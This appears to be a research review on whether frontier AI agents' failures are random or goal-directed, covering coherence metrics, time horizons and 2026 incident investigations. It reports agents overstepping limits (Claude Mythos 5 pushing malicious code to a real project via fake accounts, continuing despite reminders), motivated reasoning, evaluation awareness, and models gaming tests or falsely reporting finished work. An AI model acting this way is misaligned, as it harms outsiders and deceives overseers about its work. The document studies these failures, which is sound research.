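The best model fails one-fourteenth as often as the worst, and there is no sign that failures become more erratic as they get rarer. Almost all of the best model's failures recur on every run, but they come from only about a dozen questions, so this could be a quirk of the test. For the other models in the table, roughly three to five failures in ten would not recur on every run.

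A failure that repeats on one question often doesn't extend to similar questions. The questions came in families of four similar versions, and among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had it on only one version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong and mostly answered the other three correctly. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by overlooking a partly hidden object. These errors are systematic, but they come from misperceiving the image rather than from pursuing a wrong goal.

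More reasoning made the models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35.3% of families right at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. The benefit was much larger for symbols and text than for images. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that a bigger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for most models. However, a score for whole families also rises when a model simply knows more answers.

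### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in 50% of attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task, now usually six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people took, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. When an agent with a two-hour horizon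 succeeds at a two-hour task, it typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in early 2026 that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

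The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

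Success also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks have results that a computer can check. The November update added tasks that require more judgment, including designing new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports and 41 times as long as the one Google reports.

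METR's definition of a task gives some support to the critics' view that a longer time horizon means more coherence. A thousand one-hour math problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. But long tasks also demand more knowledge and skill, and a model that writes a correct program in one go has fewer chances to go off task. The time horizon combines coherence with these other abilities in one number.

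### Small slips over many steps

A small improvement in steadiness can greatly extend the tasks an agent can finish. Suppose each step has the same chance *s* of a slip from which the agent never recovers. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s*, the chance of failure at each step, is 0.5%, the agent completes a 200-step task about 37% of the time. Reducing *s* to 0.1% raises that to about 82%, and increases the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from about 138 steps to about 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99.5% to 99.9%.

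The agent can improve this much by repairing more of its slips, even if it makes just as many. If it slips on 2% of its steps and repairs 75% of those slips, the unrepaired rate is 0.5%. If it repairs 95%, the rate is 0.1%. Noticing an error and returning to the task is part of what people mean by coherence, so the critics have a good case here.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested execution separately from planning and knowledge in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when small models were almost perfect on a single turn. This supports the view that scale improves consistency, at least on a task with one clear rule.

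But the chance of a mistake rose as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make one when their earlier mistakes were still in the text. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before answering greatly reduced it. An agent with this problem can start well and then get worse, much as the vending-machine agent did after it misread a delivery.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant failure rate could explain METR's results. An agent would have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would halve with every additional horizon's length, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would then be

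ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete tasks of nearly four hours 80% of the time.

METR's figure for the best public models in early 2026 was only about an hour and a half. Across a number of models, Metavert puts the 80% horizon at between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. A single constant failure rate would make it about a third, so that model doesn't fit well. Measurement error may explain part of the difference. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans tends to make 80% horizons look too short and the strongest models' 50% horizons look too long.

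Tasks of the same length also differ in whether the agent can do them at all. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

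So most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were consistent. If we score each task as a single pass-or-fail test, as in the unit-test version of error-incoherence, variance can make up at most about 17% of the total error, whatever the success rates on the mixed tasks. This result covers only one narrow range of task lengths, so it doesn't contradict the finding that error-incoherence rises with the number of actions. But it shows that a model can fail many long tasks every time it tries them.

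### Why rarer failures can look more erratic

Agents can finish longer tasks even if their remaining failures still differ from run to run, as the compounding example shows. The table gives scores for an agent that attempts many 200-step tasks. At every step, the agent has the same chance of making a slip it doesn't recover from, and one such slip makes it fail the task.

| Unrecovered slips per step | Tasks completed | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
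|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In each successive row of the table, the agent slips less often and completes more tasks. Error-incoherence rises from almost 0 to almost 1, as it does when a model gets better at a two-option question, while outcome consistency falls sharply and then recovers. A reader who looked at only one column could conclude that the agent was becoming more coherent or less coherent, although the only change in the agent is that it slips less often.

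Researchers could compare real agents by their rate of unrecovered slips. A falling rate is evidence that an agent is getting better at staying on course, whether the random share of its errors rises or falls. To measure it, they would need to know where each run went wrong and whether the agent could have recovered, and a success rate alone doesn't show either. They could also stop a run halfway, restart it several times from the same point, and see whether the outcomes still differ.

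The total number of an agent's failures usually matters more to its users than how those failures divide into bias and variance. But erratic failures can cause problems even when they are rare. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

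### Steady work for whatever goal

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's. A repeated-run test records only whether the agent did what the task required, so an agent that gives up gets the same score as one that completes a different project.

Time horizons don't reveal much about goals either. METR supplies the goal of each task, so a long horizon shows that an agent can work steadily toward a goal it was given. The agent may carry nothing over to the next task. Some of the runs that count toward a long horizon also serve a different aim from the one METR intended. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, according to Metavert. An agent that cheats on a day-long task may have worked consistently toward a passing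 score the whole time. To find out what an agent is trying to do, researchers have to separate its ability from its goal-directedness, meaning how fully it uses that ability toward a given goal.

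## Are the failures of recent frontier models random or systematic?

Benchmarks with answer keys measure how often a model is wrong, but not what it does when it departs from its instructions during a long, open-ended task. The best evidence on that comes from incidents that AI companies and government evaluators investigated in 2026. A failure looks more systematic if the model repeats it when researchers replay the situation, and if the model's steps serve one aim.

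### An attack during a cybersecurity test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a practice network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests deliberately allow internet access and switch off some safety filters. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

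Every step in this run served the exercise, whereas the vending-machine agent that wrote to the FBI had wandered from its task. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in only nine of 43 runs. If we score each run as pass or fail, variance makes up 79% of the error, so the failure looks mostly random.

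Replays of the worst run look much less random. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model just before it submitted the code. Agents on long jobs periodically summarize their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.

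Even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25.

Chance seems to have played a large part in which runs went wrong, but once the model was about to attack in this run, it reliably went ahead. The replays all start from one run, so they can't show whether the other eight would have been as repeatable.

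### Answers that contradict the conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues also paused the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer. With about four of the additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding more evidence improved the model's answers but did not change its behavior.

The model therefore acted consistently and, given enough evidence, answered fairly consistently, but its answers conflicted with its actions. Error-incoherence would not measure this conflict because it never compares the two.

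Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

One possible reason for the gap is that a question brings up something the model doesn't otherwise consider. In the replays where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to test this.

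### Bad arguments in one direction

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument for this claim that they judged clearly invalid. For example, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files.

The model's judgment erred in a consistent direction, since all the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let it continue. Less capable Anthropic models used fewer invalid arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

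This argument has a weakness. The maintainer really was a person unconnected with the exercise, so a model didn't need bad arguments to reach the right conclusion. A fuller test would include simulated maintainers, to see whether the model ever uses bad arguments to conclude that they are real.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four other incidents includes a comparison that avoids this problem. Claude models in cybersecurity exercises had reached the open internet through a configuration mistake, although they had been told in their prompts that they had no access to it. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized evidence as real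 in about 1% of its actions.

The two cases involved the same model and the same evidence, and differed only in context. The prompt had ruled out internet access, which was a reason for doubt, but it hardly justifies ignoring or explaining away almost all the evidence from nearly 1,900 actions.

### Momentum, and a lucky stop

Anthropic also tested whether the model kept going partly because it had already started. Its researchers replayed the run from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

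| Model's turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Mythos 5 usually obeyed a reminder to stay in scope at first, but after a few turns of its own work it was more likely to carry on as before. This fits neither a firm goal of staying in scope, which would have made it stop however old the reminder was, nor a goal of attacking outsiders, which would have made it ignore even a fresh one. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth, and found no evidence in any of the three of a goal beyond the assigned exercise.

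The failure is therefore systematic, but it served a narrow aim given by the people who set the task. The model gave too little weight to the limits on how it could pursue that aim, whereas the CoinRun player had learned a different aim from the one its designers intended.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model eventually identified its target as real and immediately stopped. When Anthropic replayed the situation, the model continued its attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck, and the original run alone would have made the model seem more trustworthy than it was.

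Claude Opus 4.7 repeated a different kind of mistake. In four runs of one exercise, it attacked the same real company, which shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the task. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so the mistake looks more like a recurring false belief than a consistent disregard for permission.

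### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Replays of a single incident can't show how common this behavior is. So Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason the model gave for not completing an attack |
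|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5's 60% rate doesn't show whether it attacked every time in some scenarios or some of the time in all of them. The researchers ran each scenario five times with this model, so a breakdown by scenario would help distinguish the two.

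It also matters why a model stops, because one that gives up when it can't open an account has the same aim as one that succeeds. A more capable model may get past the obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues think this might partly explain why attacks increased from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less often, but they also recognized more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the better behavior. The improvement therefore may not show that models can become more capable without this failure getting worse.

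Evaluation awareness is a growing problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a related reason. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that its tool outputs were fabricated, so it may have acted differently than it would on a real network.

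### Looking successful

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is one researcher's account of working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. The researcher reports that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems, and that they sometimes cheated.

In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new design. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as an "additive approach". When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it admitted that it hadn't.

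These errors tend to make a model's work look better than it is. If they were random, models would undersell their work about as often as they oversell it, but the researcher almost never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its work. The researcher calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes much of it to a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training rather than to one coherent goal.

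The model's ready confession supports this interpretation. If its only goal were to appear successful, it should have kept up the pretense when questioned, unless it had also learned that admitting a fault pleases people. But some of its other behavior looked more like the pursuit of a goal. When the researcher added rules against stopping early, the model gave new excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit. So a tendency can persist and adapt without being part of a single plan.

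The account relies on personal experience, not systematic counts. The researcher also chose unusually hard tasks and expects these problems to be rarer in ordinary programming. Some may reflect limited ability, since a model that can't tell good work from bad will report success too often.

### What training rewards

Redwood Research attributes these failures mainly to training that rewarded models for looking successful when graders couldn't easily check the work. Such failures would be bias from a misspecified objective, the kind that Hägele and colleagues expect to remain as models become more capable.

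Such a tendency can grow during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

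A model that tries to please its grader may have a single aim yet behave very differently from task to task, because graders reward different things. But Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs about the grader, so their result doesn't show how often a model thinks about graders without such prompting. A model with safety training might also respond differently.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect general strategies like this. Its mathematical model of how traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

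In a simplified example that is not from the paper, training consists of 10,000 attempts. One trick works on a single type of task, while pleasing the grader works on every type. If there is only one type of task, training can reward either strategy up to 10,000 times. If there are 100 types in equal numbers, training can reward the trick up to 100 times and pleasing the grader up to 10,000 times.

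If the prediction holds, the mixture of motives that Redwood Research describes could shift toward the more general ones as developers broaden training, which would make models' failures more systematic. The evidence from the incidents is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and adding training on alignment reduced the bias.

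### "Plot extenders"

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, argues that talk of motives is misplaced because language models are "plot extenders" that continue a story begun by earlier text. According to the essay, a language model can't step back and ask whether a plan that keeps failing makes sense, as a person can, and its apparent rebellions show the limits of its general intelligence.

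This fits the momentum effect well. In Mythos 5's story, everything around it was part of an exercise, and it interpreted new evidence to fit that story. The essay also explains how behavior can be repeatable and seem purposeful without a lasting goal behind it, since the same opening tends to produce the same continuation.

But models can sometimes step back. The research model did so at least once, and Opus 5 refused to attack an outside project because that was out of scope. Mythos 5 often said, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, so an inability to recognize harm does not fully explain its failure.

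The essay's comparison with human intelligence also doesn't change the practical danger much. A maintainer facing malicious code and many fake accounts is no safer if the attacker is only continuing a story.

### Which failures become incidents

Published incidents are a poor guide to the overall mix of failures, because people are more likely to investigate and report behavior that looks purposeful. When an agent loops, crashes or loses track of its task, its developers usually treat this as a bug and rerun the agent.

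Suppose that 10,000 runs fail, 9,900 of them aimlessly and 100 in pursuit of an unwanted goal. If developers publish half of the purposeful failures and one in a thousand of the aimless ones, readers will see about 50 purposeful failures and 10 aimless ones. About five-sixths of the published failures will be purposeful, compared with 1% of all failures.

Severity has a similar effect. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and an agent that kept forgetting its aim would probably not have got as far. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no further cases as severe as the four incidents. This suggests such cases are rare, but a search like this wouldn't count ordinary confusion. Some studies are also designed to look for purposeful misconduct. Anthropic (2026)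 describes its simulations from that summer as showing what happens when researchers actively look for substantial misalignment.

Selection can't explain everything in the incident reports, because it affects which cases researchers replay but not whether the model does the same thing in 25 out of 25 replays. The 100 scenarios are less selective than the replays, although AISI modeled them on the original incident. Evaluators also publish some searches that find nothing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

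## Measuring coherence separately from ability

An agent that loses track of its instructions will score badly on most benchmarks, and so will one that follows them faithfully but lacks the skill. Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

effectiveness ≈ capability × fraction of it applied coherently.

In the earlier example, the less coherent system was more effective, applying 30% of a capability of 100. A benchmark score is closer to the product of capability and the fraction applied than to either factor. A score of 30 could also come from a system that applies 80% of a capability of 37.5, so researchers who want to know the fraction need a second measurement.

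A coherence score that gives credit for success will rise with capability even if coherence stays the same. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, recommends measuring how strongly a safety score correlates with general capability and designing tests that control for capability.

Different scores can also move in opposite directions as models improve. Error-incoherence tends to rise when errors become rarer. Graham and colleagues computed four other measures from the raw data published by Hägele and colleagues, including the flip rate, or how often a model departs from its most common answer. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families, but error-incoherence was higher in two of them.

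The lower flip rate is good evidence that the larger models changed their answers less often, but not that they were more coherent in any deeper sense. A model that knows the answer will usually repeat it, so more knowledge alone can lower the flip rate.

### Comparing performance with separately measured skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities toward a given goal. Their measure is

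(actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance).

Achievable performance is how well the model would do if it fully used its relevant skills, and random performance is how well it would do by choosing actions at random. A score of 1 means the model fully used those skills, so even a weak model can score 1.

The tasks use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Averaging nine measurements cuts the typical error to a third.

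To estimate the achievable height, the researchers had the model measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters. One model measures well enough to reach 17 but builds towers of 16.5, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A more skilled model could reach 17.4 but builds towers of 16.6, which gives 1.6/2.4 = 0.67. The second model builds taller towers but uses a smaller share of its ability.

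Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The model had to think of possible arrangements, work out their heights and choose the best. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers while random errors altered some of its actions and excerpts from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task kept all of this and also made the block heights unknown.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before continuing. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities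 fully.

The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. The ranking was not strongly related to skill. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. So these results give little support to either side of the dispute.

The researchers also dropped runs that did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, which happened more often with smaller models. Some of those runs may have been the least coherent, so leaving them out could make small models look more coherent than they are. The researchers left out reasoning models too, because these often invented the environment's replies.

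The method assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. If a model is careless on both, the method will underestimate its ability and so overestimate its goal-directedness. Goal-directedness also differs from consistency between runs. A builder that takes exactly one measurement every time is perfectly consistent, but that doesn't make it goal-directed.

### Predicting behavior from a goal

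The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number by comparing two predictions. One prediction is that the system acts at random. The other is that it tends to choose actions that serve a particular goal, at whatever level of competence fits its behavior best, and is otherwise as random as possible. The score for each decision is the average of

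ln *p*<sub>goal</sub> − ln *p*<sub>random</sub>,

where each *p* is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system actually took.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

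If nobody knows the goal, the researchers search a set of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the behavior. In principle, this could reveal that a system has learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun player, for example, should score low for pursuing the coin and high for pursuing the end of the level.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower its score. For a known goal, the score also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, even though the agent played optimally each time, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent aimed for it. Scores from tasks of different difficulty are therefore not directly comparable.

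This approach doesn't separate coherence from ability either. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the right way 80% of the time, and so might a mouse with perfect smell that gets distracted on every fifth trip. Both score 0.19. Everitt and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier measures, including this one.

Any system that always responds in the same way, like the robot that only twitches, is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. Researchers would have to choose outcomes outside the text, such as whether a program works, and they could miss the model's goal if they chose the wrong ones.

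### Keeping difficulty fixed or low

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B could find its way through grids with walls. The model made more wrong moves on larger and more crowded grids, which could reflect limited ability. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers kept the difficulty the same but rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal.

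In another test, the grids contained a key but no door to unlock. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. A lack of navigation skill doesn't easily explain why so many of the errors were in that direction.

Finally, they trained probes, small programs that decode information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the agent's own map of the grid. The map was coarse, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with it. The map helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a weak goal, because an agent that walks straight to the wrong square may have the wrong map. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether coherence changes with capability.

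Another solution is to ask questions that are easy for every model. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this for tendencies such as risk aversion, where either too much or too little can cause failure. In their model, the chance of success is proportional to

σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*<sub>low</sub>)) × σ(*a*(*b*<sub>high</sub> − *θ*)),

where *θ* is the strength of the tendency, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steep it is. Success is likely when *θ* lies between the two limits. For example, a model that slightly prefers red might take a red pot containing $100 over a blue one containing $101, but only a strong preference for red would make it turn down a blue pot containing $200.

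Estimates of a tendency from one set of questions predicted behavior on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides more rubrics and questions for this kind of test. The original study's four tendencies did not include coherence, but easy questions would help measure it too.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions to measure coherence separately from ability. Each is short and clear, and either the stakes are high or one answer is plainly better. One is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. A model that splits evenly between two positions on a question counts as having two. The 16 standard OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06 positions.

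Scores this close to the minimum leave little room for a trend. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and they acknowledge that their questions may favor models trained on similar ones.

### Choices that can reverse a trend

**Fixed tasks or tasks at the edge of ability.** On the fixed 200-step tasks in the earlier example, the agent that slipped less often succeeded far more often. If each agent instead gets tasks it can finish half the time, both succeed equally often. Fixed tasks show whether a stronger model does the same work more steadily. Tasks at the edge of ability are more relevant to Sohl-Dickstein's forecast, because he assumes people will give smarter models harder work.

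Matching success rates also reveals differences in consistency that overall accuracy can't explain. Of two models that each succeed on half of their attempts, one might always solve the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. The outcome-consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use would be 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

Researchers can measure capability with a benchmark index or by model size. An index score depends on how effectively a system uses its capability, so it includes some coherence. If two systems have capability 100 and apply 30% and 60% of it coherently, they score 30 and 60. The second then looks more capable, and coherence seems to rise with capability even though the underlying capability is identical. Model size avoids this problem but doesn't account for differences in training, and a new small model can outperform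 an old large one.

Coherence can fall with size within each model family but appear to rise with capability when families are pooled. Suppose it falls from 60% to 55% between the small and large models of an old family, and from 80% to 75% in a newer, more capable family. A line through all four models slopes upward. Studying a single family avoids this problem, but that family may be unusual. A useful check is to recalculate the trend with each family left out in turn, as Wang and colleagues did after finding that more capable models were more averse to tedious tasks. The trend was weakest without the Gemini models, with a correlation of 0.49.

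**Sampling temperature** controls how random the sampling is. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports that every model looks perfectly consistent at temperature zero. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked models each question ten times and counted the questions on which a model gave the same answer at least nine times.

| Model | Consistent at 0.3 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 | Accuracy from 0.3 to 1.0 |
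|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 48.5% → 46.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 64.5% → 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 80.5% → 80.5% |

At any one temperature, the more accurate models in the table are more consistent. But if someone ran DeepSeek at 0.3 and the 8B Llama at 1.0, DeepSeek would be more consistent (74% to 50%) despite being less accurate. Accuracy scores give little sign of this effect because they hardly change with temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) likewise found that temperature made almost no difference to the average scores of four newer models.

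Researchers can't always run models at the same temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that changing the temperature has no effect on some reasoning models, including those from DeepSeek, whose documentation states this.

In the ladder study, the smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning beat the largest without it, so a comparison that mixes the two settings can rank a smaller model above a larger one. Reasoning also affects how researchers should measure variation. Arghal and colleagues found that once their agent had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, so they had to repeat whole runs to see how much its choices varied.

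### What a comparison should report

A claim that coherence rises or falls with capability should come with at least the following:

- the measure of coherence, and each model's accuracy on the same tasks;
- success rates for individual tasks, since an average can't distinguish occasional slips from tasks the model always fails;
- a second measure that doesn't use the answer key, such as the flip rate;
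- results on fixed tasks and on tasks matched to each model's ability;
- the trend within each model family as well as across all models, using both size and an index where possible;
- the temperature, reasoning setting and number of attempts, and whether the order of options varied, because of position bias;
- how many runs the researchers excluded for each model, and why;
- the uncertainty in the trend, which is often large with a dozen or so models.

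## Which unit should be coherent: one output, a persona, a model or a team of agents

Most measurements so far come from asking the same model the same question many times. But a model can play many characters, each character's words come from thousands of separate computations, and companies increasingly run models in teams. Coherence at one of these levels doesn't guarantee coherence at the next, so the effect of greater capability on coherence can differ between levels.

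| Unit | It is coherent if | How the next unit up can still be incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass, the computation behind a single token | Its probabilities fit together | Random draws from those probabilities lead to conflicting replies |
| A persona, the character in a conversation | It keeps the same values and aims from message to message | Another prompt calls up a character with opposite aims |
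| A model, across all its conversations | Its choices fit one set of goals whatever the prompt | Several copies undo or neglect each other's work |
| A team of agents | Its members' work adds up to one aim | – |

### One forward pass

A single forward pass can give probabilities that are wrong or spread across several tokens, but it is hard to say what it would mean for one to be incoherent. The same text gives the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a pass has none of the variance that researchers measure across attempts. Those probabilities also always add up to 100%, so a bookmaker could not exploit them with a set of bets that guarantees a profit.

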